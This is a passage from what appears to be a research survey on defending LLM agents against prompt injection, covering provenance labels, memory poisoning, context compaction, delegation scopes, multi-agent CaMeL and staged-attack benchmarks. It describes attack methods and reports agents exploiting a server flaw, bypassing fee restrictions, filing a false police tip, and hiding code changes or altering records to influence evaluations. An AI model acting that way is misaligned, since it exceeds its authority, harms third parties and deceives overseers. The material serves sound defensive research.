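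Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can always get such cases right if it considers only a step's own constraint and whether that constraint changed. The proof compares two plans in which a step looks identical to such a rule, but uses an earlier result that is still valid in one plan and out of date in the other. The rule makes the same choice in both plans, so it either redoes a valid step needlessly or keeps one that relies on an outdated result.

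The solution is to ask a language model only what the user changed, and let ordinary software follow the recorded dependencies. On 188 artificial test plans, GPT-4o recovered 28% of the possible savings when it judged each step separately, and reused 30 results that were no longer valid. When it only had to identify what the user changed, it recovered all the savings and reused no invalid results. On a travel-planning benchmark, reusing valid work cost 43% less than starting again.

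Chowdhury wrote the changes from templates or paraphrased them, and real users are likely to be less clear. "Leave out the electricity bill" might mean that the agent shouldn't pay it, or that the manager shouldn't see it either. The method also requires a complete record. If dependencies might be missing from it, the software can assume that a step depends on everything, but it then discards more work than necessary, much as cautious labels block harmless steps.

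If the agent has already paid the electricity company, discarding the result does not bring the money back. Chowdhury's method does not cover tools with effects like this. The record would show that the payment no longer serves the request, but the user would have to authorise getting a refund as a new task.

Anyone who can change the user's request can also change which steps seem to serve it. If an email says that the user has cancelled the cleaners' payment, the agent must not treat the email as a change to the request. The model that interprets changes to the request should therefore read only the user's messages.

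### Intent has no "after"

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, object to calling any of this verification. They separate two checks that a system might make before an action: whether the action follows the rules, for example by staying within a budget, and whether it does what the user wanted. The software can predict the result of the first check and confirm it later, but nobody can confirm the second, because it depends on what was in the user's mind. Users can give feedback, but a user who accepts a result may only be tolerating it, and people judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out.

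Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report two separate results: a pass or fail on the rules, and an estimate, presented as uncertain, of whether the action matches the user's intent. They criticise the name of *Verifiable Intent*, a standard from Mastercard and Google for purchases by agents, because it suggests that someone has verified what the user meant. They do consider its cryptography sound, and it ties limits such as the amount and the merchant to the user's authorisation.

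An estimate still has to lead to a decision to act or stop. Bhatia and Neuman would require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse, but they see no objective way to set the confidence threshold, since there is no record of true intentions to test it against. Wrong actions go through if the threshold is too low, and if it is too high, the agent asks for confirmation so often that users approve without reading. Stopping can also cause harm. In their example, an agent pays a deposit on a flat, then a security monitor halts the application because the letting agency demands too much personal data, and the user loses the deposit.

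Rule-based systems partly address the uncertainty about what the user wants. ROPE and AgentTracer compare an action with rules derived from the request, which can definitively show whether the action follows those rules without any claim about the user's mind. ROPE fixes its rules before the agent starts, so a user could review them first. The uncertainty remains, but only in the single step of translating the request into rules, which can still be done poorly, as ROPE's results with weaker routers showed.

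She and colleagues' labelling offers some evidence that the estimate can be good. Two of them independently judged whether each of 188 runs contained a misaligned action, and they disagreed on only eight. People can apparently tell fairly consistently whether a step fits a written request, at least in short runs. But their agreement shows how a careful reader would interpret the request, and the user might have meant something else.

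### Steps that nobody requested

An agent can also take an unrequested step when no attacker is involved. Yao and colleagues examined 100 of AgentTracer's logs that contained no injected instructions. AgentTracer marked 38 of 394 steps as departures from the request. The researchers reviewed those 38 steps by hand and concluded that 13 were false alarms and 25, or about 6% of all the steps, were real departures.

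Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more serious cases on real websites. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a police department's page about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the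 description, although the page contained no description. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never passed on for investigation.

Nobody had planted an instruction on the page, so there was no attacker's influence to detect. A strict integrity policy would have blocked the submission, but only because it blocks nearly every sensitive action after an agent has read a web page. ProvenanceGuard's check on values would probably have skipped the false statement, since an agent is supposed to compose the text of a message. Its check for other interpretations would have flagged the submission, but it would also have stopped almost every other step, because a request to invent tasks permits so many actions.

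Working around a fee to get data is a different kind of failure. If the agent needs the data for its task, the step contributes to the user's goal, and Task Shield would give it a positive score. But needing the data does not give the agent permission to bypass the fee. The goal check therefore has to run alongside a check on whether the agent has the authority to take the step, which is another reason to report the two results separately.

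AgentTracer's logs can help determine whether an agent departed from the user's goal on its own or because of an injection. AgentTracer traces a chain of unrequested steps back to its beginning. If the chain starts from an outside source, such as a web page, it reports an injection. Otherwise, it treats the departure as a possible misunderstanding or error by the agent. It connects the steps using the agent's written reasoning, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge may not faithfully reflect the agent's actual reasoning.

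That weakness matters most if the agent has an aim of its own. Anthropic describes test cases in which a model acts against the user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation, sometimes by altering records or hiding a code change. An agent that hides a code change could also state a harmless subtask for it, and ProvenanceGuard would then compare the tool with that subtask.

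## Keeping the record across memory, sessions and other agents

Most of the mechanisms so far keep their records within one run of one agent. On longer jobs, an agent condenses conversations that get too long, saves notes for later sessions and passes subtasks to other agents. Each time, a model writes new text from old text, and the software may then treat the new text as the agent's own. In the bills example, the stranger's request for the user's private mail might exist a few weeks later only as a line in the agent's notes.

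### How an agent shortens its history

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how popular coding agents shorten the conversation as they approach this limit, a process called context compaction. OpenAI's Codex sends the whole conversation to a model with a fixed instruction to summarise it. The summary replaces the conversation, and the next summary builds on it. Google's Gemini CLI works the same way, while Claude Code and OpenCode can also shorten or remove old tool results.

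Agents usually store the full transcript but no longer work from it, because summarising it again for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and that writing the summary takes about 26 minutes.

Removing whole messages leaves the labels on the others intact. A summary is harder to label because one line may combine several messages. It also can't preserve everything a later check might need. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. Answers based on its output were little better than guesses. The test covered facts, not sources, but it suggests that software should store labels separately instead of relying on the summary to include the source of each line.

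Suppose the agent summarizes its conversation after opening the stranger's email. The summary might list three remaining tasks: pay the cleaning firm, email the manager, and forward the user's mail to an outside address. The user asked for the first two and the stranger asked for the third, but the list doesn't show that. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), the summary format has no field for a note's origin, so a note taken from a file looks the same as one from the user.

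This also undermines systems that work out permissions from the user's request, because they may treat the model's summary as the request. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested this with Progent. After compaction by a small model, injections that Progent had previously blocked succeeded about as often as they did on an undefended agent. The proposed remedy gives the agent the summary but gives the permission checker only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and never rewrites. A stranger's sentence would then reach the checker only if the user pasted it into a message.

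### One label for the whole summary

The safe label for a summary is the join of the labels on everything the model read while writing it, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that follows this rule for agents that keep data between requests.

In the bills example, the summary might draw on these four sources:

| Source | Its own label |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted, everyone |
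| The manager's address, from the company directory | Trusted, {user, manager} |
| The cleaning firm's bill | Untrusted, {user, cleaning firm} |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted, {user, stranger} |

The join is (untrusted, {user}). With only this label, the agent can no longer show that the user asked for the payment or that the manager's address came from the directory. Under a strict integrity policy, it could not even send the manager a message that used nothing from the emails.

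A running label never becomes less restrictive, as *APPA* (2026) proves, so the loss accumulates over a long session. Labelling each item separately avoids this but requires working out which passages each item came from. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the trade-off for agent memory. One label per session never misses an untrusted source but is impractical for interactive agents. Separate labels are more usable, but an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between sources, so an item may be labelled as more trusted than it should be. AgentKernel accepts that risk and uses a separate list of permitted operations as a backstop.

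A reasonable compromise for summaries is to copy the user's messages word for word, keeping their trusted label, and to give the model's summary of everything else the cautious label.

### A note read a month later

Agents also save notes and search them in later sessions. Suppose the agent turns the stranger's sentence into a note: "Copies of the user's mail go to the archive address." Next month, the user asks for another summary of the bills. The agent retrieves the note and proposes to forward the mail, even though the stranger's email isn't in the new conversation.

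*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this failure, in which the part of the text that triggers an action survives while the suspicious wording and the source disappear. It proposes that rewriting a memory must never give it more authority than its source had. *MemPoison* (2026) found that some notes do harm only in combination or after a later event triggers them, so checking each note when the agent saves it is not enough. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that defences built for ordinary prompt injection only partly cover these attacks.

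### MemLineage's chain of ancestors

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, present a system that keeps a record of what each note was derived from. It works like this:

1. When the agent saves an entry, the software records who wrote it, a trust level, and digital fingerprints of its source and of the text in the model's context at the time. It signs the record with the writer's key and adds it to a log that nobody can alter or shorten unnoticed.
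2. The software lists the earlier entries that were in the model's context as the new entry's parents. It gives each parent a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence on the new entry.
3. It works out the new entry's trust level from its parents.
4. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature and the log, drops the entry if either check fails, and otherwise tags it with its trust level.
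5. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, the software checks the entries that the action relies on.

Unlike NeuroTaint's cross-session labels, the signature prevents outsiders from adding entries or changing trust levels. But it proves only who wrote an entry. The agent itself wrote the note about the archive address, so the signature on that note is valid.

The trust levels are 0 for trusted material, 1 for text derived from trusted material, 2 for text derived from untrusted material and 3 for outside text. For an entry c with parents p, weights w and a threshold τ, the rule is:

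trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

For example, the note might have the stranger's email as one parent, with level 3 and weight 0.9, and the user's request as another, with level 0 and weight 0.4. If the threshold is 0.3, both parents count and the note gets level 3. A derived entry counts as trusted only if every parent above the threshold is trusted. If no parent is above the threshold, the entry counts as fully trusted, so raising the threshold makes the system less strict.

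Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along any chain of entries in which every link is above the threshold, no matter how many sessions the chain spans. The proof takes one link at a time, showing that if an entry is untrusted and its link to the next is above the threshold, the rule makes the next one untrusted too.

The guarantee therefore depends on the weights. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, so the label always survives, at the cost of marking notes that the stranger's email never influenced. Another method asks a second model to score each parent. Ouyang and Hou calculated what would happen if such a model gave the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the one before:

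| Times the agent has rewritten the text | Weight of the last link | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Label kept | Label kept | Label kept |
| 2 | 0.63 | Label kept | Label kept | Label kept |
| 3 | 0.44 | Label kept | Label kept | Label lost |
| 5 | 0.22 | Label kept | Label lost | Label lost |

A threshold that works for a single summary can therefore fail for a summary of summaries.

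Before a sensitive action, the software finds the retrieved entries that the call's arguments refer to and checks whether any are untrusted. It also applies rules about which sources may supply each argument. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user may supply the recipient of a payment, but an outsider's to-do item may not. If a call fails either check, the software can refuse it, ask the user, remove the untrusted entries and let the agent try again, or replace the bad argument with a value from an authorised source. The agent can still use untrusted notes to answer questions.

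MemLineage would block the forwarding of mail next month. It would also block a payment to the cleaning firm that used a remembered account number, unless the developer had marked the firm's bills as a trusted source.

### Scripted tests and live models

The main evaluation uses a deterministic test harness, in which scripts supply the attacks and no language model makes any decisions. The figures are attack success rates:

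| Defence | Outsider's entry without a valid signature | Planted entry under the agent's signature | Outside text that the agent rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MemLineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ouyang and Hou ran this test 1,000 times and got identical results. The results are good evidence that the code follows its rules, and they isolate the effect of the ancestor record, because nothing else differs between the last two rows. But the 100% rates are built into the scripts, so they don't measure how often a real model would save the stranger's sentence in a usable form or obey it later. The test also gave every parent a weight of 1, so it did not depend on a model's judgement of influence.

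Live models made the harmful call much less often. In one test, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful call in 5 of 20 runs, GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10, and GPT-5.2 in none. With MemLineage, no model made the call, though 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%.

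Ouyang and Hou also tried six pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo's banking suite, using an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. All six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none with it. The agent completed two of the six user tasks when the software refused bad calls, and four when it replaced the bad arguments instead. However, the researchers took the replacement values from the benchmark's answers. A real system would need a trusted source for them, such as a bank's invoice records.

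If the software fails to record a note's parents, MemLineage treats the note as trusted and allows the attack. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes without parents, but it also blocked one of four harmless workflows, the one in which the agent acted on an instruction that the user had saved directly.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests another design, which fixes each note's authority by its origin when the note is written. No attack succeeded against this design after up to eight intervening sessions, while 51% to 61% succeeded against undefended agents. A lineage-based defence included for comparison gave no protection against one kind of data theft, because it looked for conflicts with registered values and an attacker's new address does not conflict with any.

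### Authority that only narrows

When an agent passes a subtask to another agent, it also has to pass on some permission to act. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that this permission can shrink at each handover but never grow. Whoever starts the session first declares its intent, which for the bills task might look like this:

| Part of the declaration | Example |
|---|---|
| Task objective | Pay this month's bills and send my manager a summary |
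| Permitted resources | The bills folder, the mailbox, the directory and the current account |
| Permitted actions | Read, pay and send email |
| Prohibitions | Never touch the savings account or the password settings |

Prohibitions override everything else. The declaration is fixed before the agents start, and software outside the model enforces it, so nothing a model writes can widen it.

Each agent also has a scope, made up of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

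(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the permissions that both scopes include, and all the prohibitions from either. Suppose the main agent gives the last step to an email agent whose role covers sending email and editing calendars. The email agent may send email, but it can't edit calendars because the main agent had no permission to do so. It can't read the mailbox either, so if the stranger's sentence reaches it inside the draft summary, it can't fetch the private mail.

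It could still send the summary itself to the stranger. Muruaga leaves detailed checks on arguments, such as an email's recipient, to other systems.

The software also limits how far agents may delegate and how much total damage they may do. Whatever earlier agents have used counts against a sub-agent's limits. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent could damage never grows from one handover to the next. The set can stay the same size, however, so a careless grant at the start can pass down the whole chain.

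The forbidden combinations apply to the whole session, so an agent might be allowed to read confidential files or send external email, but not both. The list has to be complete. On InjecAgent, the rules blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed one forbidden pair. Some tasks need a pair that is usually dangerous. For example, paying a bill means reading outside text and then sending money, so the declared intent would have to lift any ban on that pair.

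In 99 scripted chains with two to eight handovers, the software made the expected decision every time. This test, like MemLineage's harness, mainly checks that the code follows its rules. Muruaga also simulated a fully compromised model on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. The rules reduced the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100%, depending on the environment, to zero. Unwanted changes, such as extra calendar events, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%, and most of those that remained used a type of action that the user's task also needed. The rules lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals and by 13.9 without them. The AgentDojo tests used one agent at a time, so they support the session rules but don't test the narrowing.

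The history of actions resets with each session. An agent can therefore read confidential mail in one session and send it out in the next without breaking a rule, and Muruaga's own tests confirmed that this attack works. Preventing it would require a record, kept across sessions, of where the data came from.

### Staying within the original grant

An agent can also exceed its task gradually without handing anything over. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, give the example of a user who asks for free meeting slots. The assistant reads the calendar, searches related emails, infers a conflict and messages a colleague about rescheduling. The user's account permits every step, but the user asked only for a calendar lookup. Zhang and colleagues call this authorization drift, and their system, RAC, checks each call against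 the permissions left by earlier steps:

1. The session starts with a grant of actions, resources, purposes and conditions.
2. When the agent proposes a call that uses an earlier result, the software finds the accepted step that produced the result. It confirms the match with a fingerprint of the output.
3. It loads the permissions stored with that step and blocks the call if it exceeds them.
4. If the call passes, the software stores the same or narrower permissions for the steps that follow. A blocked call leaves nothing behind for later calls to build on.

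Under RAC, neither the agent's own explanation of a step nor a resource that appears only in free text ever counts as evidence. RAC would therefore block forwarding the mail, which the grant does not cover. It would probably also reject the cleaning firm's account number, unless the grant already included it.

RAC also requires all of a call's inputs to come from the same earlier step. The monthly summary combines bills that the agent opened in separate steps, so RAC would block the agent from sending it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks legitimate work and leave a rule for merging permissions to future research. Keeping only the permissions that all the sources share would be safe, but there might not be any. If one report may go only to the manager and another only to the accountant, no one would be allowed to receive a summary of both.

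On the researchers' own set of 1,248 workflows, RAC missed none of the 1,008 violations, while the best simpler method missed 509. The correct answers came from the same rules that RAC enforces, so a perfect score was likely. A better test used 300 plans from a language model that had no information about RAC. Among decisions with a clear right answer, RAC blocked 207 of the 223 violations it reached (93%), and the best simpler method blocked 163 of 237 (69%). Most of RAC's misses involved earlier notes with incomplete evidence of their origin. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the single-source rule would stop ordinary work.

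### Separating instructions from data between agents

Narrow permissions limit what a misled agent can do, but they don't stop the stranger's sentence from misleading it. CaMeL prevents this for a single agent by hiding outside text from the planner, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Suppose the main agent tells an email agent, "Send this summary to the manager," and pastes in a summary that contains the stranger's sentence. The email agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner reads the stranger's sentence as an instruction.

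The researchers demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a request to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents' plans did not change, but the third agent received the summary as part of its instructions and added a step that emailed the data out. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data.

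Multi-CaMeL, the proposed solution, splits every handover into a message and a set of variables. The receiving planner reads the message but sees only the names of the variables, and its program fetches their contents while it runs. The interpreter enforces two properties:

- **Instruction-channel integrity.** The message must not depend on the output of any tool.
- **Provenance preservation.** Values keep their source and reader tags when they pass between agents.

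The first property is enough to prove control flow integrity for the whole system. Each agent's plan depends only on trusted text, so replacing every handover with the receiving agent's plan gives one large plan that also depends only on trusted text. Branch steering remains possible, however. The second property lets policies on arguments work across agents, but the researchers tested Multi-CaMeL without any. The proof also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but Multi-CaMeL inherits CaMeL's failure to track some implicit flows.

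The researchers adapted AgentDojo by dividing each environment's tools among two to four agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks in each setting:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

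Protecting each agent separately already stopped nearly all the attacks. Multi-CaMeL's improvement comes from only about nine attacks across all five models, but in every one, outside text had crossed into another agent's instructions. The benchmark's attacks were not written to exploit handovers, so the proof and the Slack demonstration are stronger reasons to separate the channels than these percentages.

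On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the tasks were data-dependent.

Some failures involved the user's goal instead. A sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period. The main agent had written its plan before the answer arrived, so it sometimes carried on without noticing. In the bills example, the main agent might ask for this month's bills, receive last month's and pay them again, even though the record would correctly trace every value to the user's own folder.

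## How well the separations hold in long tasks

Researchers use "long-horizon" for two different problems. An attacker can spread an attack over many steps so that no single message looks suspicious, and a legitimate task can run for so many steps that labels and checks end up blocking it. Evidence about one problem is of little use for judging the other. A defence might stop every staged attack and still prevent the agent from finishing a legitimate task of 100 steps.

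### How long the benchmark tasks are

Most of the results so far come from short tasks. Tasks average 3.5 steps in AgentDojo and 7.1 in AgentDyn, and ProvenanceGuard's test runs averaged about two. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, counted the steps between an injected text and a later sensitive action. The median was 5 in AgentDojo's banking environment and 23 in a suite of longer tasks that runs on AgentDojo's software. Foerster and colleagues, who tested agents that operate a computer, capped their undefended runs at 15 steps to save time and money. Coding agents, by comparison, can work until their conversations reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

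### AgentLAB's staged attacks

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, built a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several turns. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, some of them from AgentDojo, and covers five types of attack:

| Attack type | Attacker | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | The user | Persuades the agent, over several turns, to do something it would refuse if asked directly |
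| Tool chaining | The user | Asks for a series of steps that each look harmless |
| Objective drifting | An outsider | Plants text that gradually changes what the agent aims for, such as the lowest price |
| Task injection | An outsider | Plants text in several places to lead the agent from the user's task to an extra one |
| Memory poisoning | An outsider | Gets the agent to save false notes that affect a later session |

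One language model plans the attack, another writes the messages and revises them as the agent responds, and a third judges whether the attack has worked. The attacker gets up to 5 turns for task injection and up to 20 for tool chaining, so these attacks are longer than a single message but still short.

The table gives attack success rates without any added defence:

| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
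|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 78% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53% | 90% | 67% | 87% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 95% | 74% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 46% | 96% | 16% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 73% | 5% | 0% | 39% |

Jiang and colleagues also report an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the model's five individual rates average 60%. All six models have since been replaced by newer ones.

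Task injection is the closest of the five to ordinary prompt injection, and staging it over several turns made it much more successful against some models. A single planted message succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2% of cases, while the staged version succeeded in 22%. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 63% to 80%. It hardly changed for Gemini and stayed at zero for Claude. The staged attack also adapts to the agent, while the single message was a fixed template, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. When Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns and the amount of rewriting separately, extra turns helped the attacker more than extra rewriting did.

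They also tested two simple defences against each type of attack. One adds a reminder to the prompt, either about safety or about what the user asked for. The other is a classifier that looks for malicious text. These are average attack success rates over the six models:

| Attack type | No defence | Reminder | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 56% | 24% | 53% |
| Tool chaining | 91% | 72% | 54% |
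| Objective drifting | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Task injection | 54% | 47% | 12% |
| Memory poisoning | 51% | 32% | 38% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single messages do not transfer reliably to staged attacks. That seems right for tool chaining and memory poisoning, but it is too pessimistic about task injection, where the classifier cut the rate to 14% or less for every model except Llama 3.1. Neither defence tracks where information came from.

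### ROPE against task injection

Ma and colleagues tried AgentLAB's task-injection cases on ROPE, which checks the origin of sensitive values before each consequential call. They ran about 250 cases with each of three models:

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 71.0% | 28.7% | 69.8% |
| Attack success, ROPE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack, ROPE | 40.9% | 45.7% | 47.2% |
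| Tasks completed under attack, best other defence with no successful attacks | 31.0% | 35.4% | 15.5% |

No attacks succeeded in 250 cases for each model, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the Wilson method. DRIFT and Progent, which rely on a model's judgement while the agent works, did worse. With Qwen3-235B, 25.4% of attacks succeeded against DRIFT and 15.1% against Progent.

Staging an attack over several steps fails against ROPE because its check doesn't depend on the number of steps. Suppose the stranger in the bills example plants one sentence in an email, another in a calendar entry, and a forwarding address in a shared file. Together they might persuade the agent to forward the user's mail when a single message would not. But the address appears in none of the texts that ROPE trusts, so the check rejects the forwarding, whether at step 3 or step 30. The number of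 steps doesn't weaken labels either, as long as the software passes them on at every step, because combining an untrusted label with others never produces a trusted one.

This argument holds only if the record lasts as long as the attack. If the agent could copy the address into the user's own contacts, or if the software lost the source when it condensed the conversation, the address might later be treated as trusted. ROPE's rule for protected records prevents the copying.

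The argument also covers only values that the attacker has to supply. Some ordinary attacks got past ROPE, such as a bad link sent to an approved recipient, and carrying them out in stages would not make them easier for it to catch. The zero on AgentLAB therefore probably reflects the goals and wording of its cases as well as the strength of the defence.

The other four attack types in AgentLAB are harder for a check on origins:

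- **Intent hijacking and tool chaining.** The user is the attacker, so the harmful values come from the request itself, which ROPE trusts completely.
- **Objective drifting.** A shopping agent may pick an expensive product after reading slanted descriptions. The product's identifier comes from the shop's catalogue either way, so its origin does not show that anything has changed.
- **Memory poisoning.** A record of origins that lasts across sessions would catch an attacker's address in a saved note. But a false note might only say that the user is relaxed about sharing files. If the user later asks the agent to post a file, the private details in it come from the user, and the note has merely made the agent less careful.

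A check on whether each step serves the user's goal might help with the last two, but Ma and colleagues tested only task injection.

### Steps and distance

Hossain and Haldar measured how misleading a count of steps can be as a guide to the influence of an injected text, which people often assume declines as more steps pass. They drew a graph from an agent's log, with one node per event and a link between each event and the next. They then added links for four kinds of recorded connection: between saving an item and later reading it, between a result and a later call that refers to it by its identifier, between calls the model made in one message, and between a call and its result.

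The sequence distance between two events is the shortest path through consecutive events, and the influence distance is the shortest path through the full graph. If an agent saves a note at step 6 and reads it at step 24, those two events are 18 steps apart in the log but directly linked in the graph. In one log, an injected text came 16 steps before the agent sent an email, and the influence distance between them was 5.

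The influence distance can never be the larger of the two, because the full graph keeps every link between consecutive events. To measure how much smaller it is, Hossain and Haldar compared 454 pairs of an injected text and a sensitive action in the longer suite. The influence distance was smaller in 96.9% of them, by a median of 9 links. Without the links between calls and their results, which are the most debatable kind, it was still smaller in 91.0% of pairs, but the median difference fell to 3 links. In the shorter banking tasks, the two distances differed in only 33.8% of pairs by that stricter measure.

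A short path is weak evidence that the text influenced the action, because paths can still run through consecutive events that passed no data between them. Among 274 pairs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Hossain and Haldar also found that a larger gap between the two distances did not significantly change the odds of a successful attack for a given number of steps in the log (p = 0.088). Each extra step lowered those odds by about 10%. The choice of model mattered far more, with attacks succeeding in 68.9% of runs with GPT-4o and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

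They also tried the influence distance as a defence, blocking any sensitive action within a set distance of untrusted text. With a limit of 2, this caught 5 more of the 201 attack actions than the same rule based on steps, and blocked no more of the 73 harmless ones. The difference could be due to chance. With a limit of 10, it caught 71 more attack actions but also blocked 34 more harmless ones. A rule such as ROPE's needs no limit, because it depends only on where the value came from.

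### Attacks that pass through several agents

In a team of agents, a bad message may have to get past several of them before it does harm. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 975 pairs of tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. Both tasks in a pair have the same goal, roles and tools, but in one, a legitimate participant misuses something it is entitled to send, such as a description of its own abilities or a claim of approval.

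A misleading description may lead a coordinating agent to ask the wrong service whether a batch of payments has approval. The attack has then succeeded locally, but the next agent might either mark the batch as ready to pay or check the evidence and hold the payments. Local success rates were often 90% or more, but the share of those successes that had real consequences ranged from 7.1% to 100%, depending on the conditions. A benchmark that tests only the first agent can therefore greatly overstate the harm.

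Liu and colleagues also built a guard that checks, at important handovers, whether a message's sender had the authority for the way the next agent wants to use it. On finance tasks with the model MiniMax-M3, the guard cut attack success from 86.1% to 53.8%, but agents also completed fewer tasks. This is far weaker than ROPE's result, but the attacker here has valid credentials and a proper role in the task, so a check on identity alone would accept the message. Records helped more with identifying the responsible agent afterwards. When evidence connected each message to the decisions it led to, the F1 score for this identification, averaged over categories, rose from 29.7% to 95.5%.

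### What 100 steps do to a label or a checker

In honest work, the chance of having read untrusted text grows with each read. Suppose each read independently has a 10% chance of bringing in untrusted text. The probability that the conversation still has its trusted label after n reads is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 12% after 20 reads.

If a checker wrongly blocks 2% of steps, again independently, it interrupts a task of n steps at least once with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 87% for 100 steps.

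| Reads or steps | Conversation still trusted | At least one wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 7 | 48% | 13% |
| 20 | 12% | 33% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 87% |

The task lengths in the first two rows are close to the averages for AgentDojo and AgentDyn. A checker that interrupts 8% of four-step tasks would look acceptable on AgentDojo. To interrupt fewer than 10% of 100-step tasks, it could wrongly block at most about one step in 950.

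Real reads and errors are not independent. An agent that works in a mailbox reads outside text almost at once, while one that works in a company database may never read any. If 10% of tasks involved only untrusted text and the rest involved none, 90% of conversations would stay trusted however long they ran, although the average chance of untrusted text per read would be the same. Wrong blocks also cluster, because a badly written rule blocks the same kind of call every time. When tasks differ like this, the calculation that assumes independence overstates how many involve untrusted text or a wrong block. It still shows how a low error rate in short runs can become a high one in long runs. ProvenanceGuard stopped 13% of successful runs on WorkBench, and if those runs had two steps each and the errors were independent, it would stop about 75% of runs with 20 steps.

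The first calculation matters most for planners that read everything, and less for FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables. Any design that checks calls can wrongly block one, but this does less damage if the agent can find another way or ask the user.

The list of people allowed to read an agent's output can shrink even faster than trust in that output falls. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about its own products, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One from Priya contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who should not see them. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes. This rule correctly keeps the figures from Marco. But if the whole conversation has a single label, the agent needs approval to send Marco even a harmless reply after reading just two emails.

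### Simulated label creep

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels build up in a team of agents. The simulation uses no language model. Each task is a random set of 4 to 20 tool calls divided among five agents, and some calls need the results of others. One call introduces a sensitive label. Any agent that handles labelled data keeps the label for the rest of the task.

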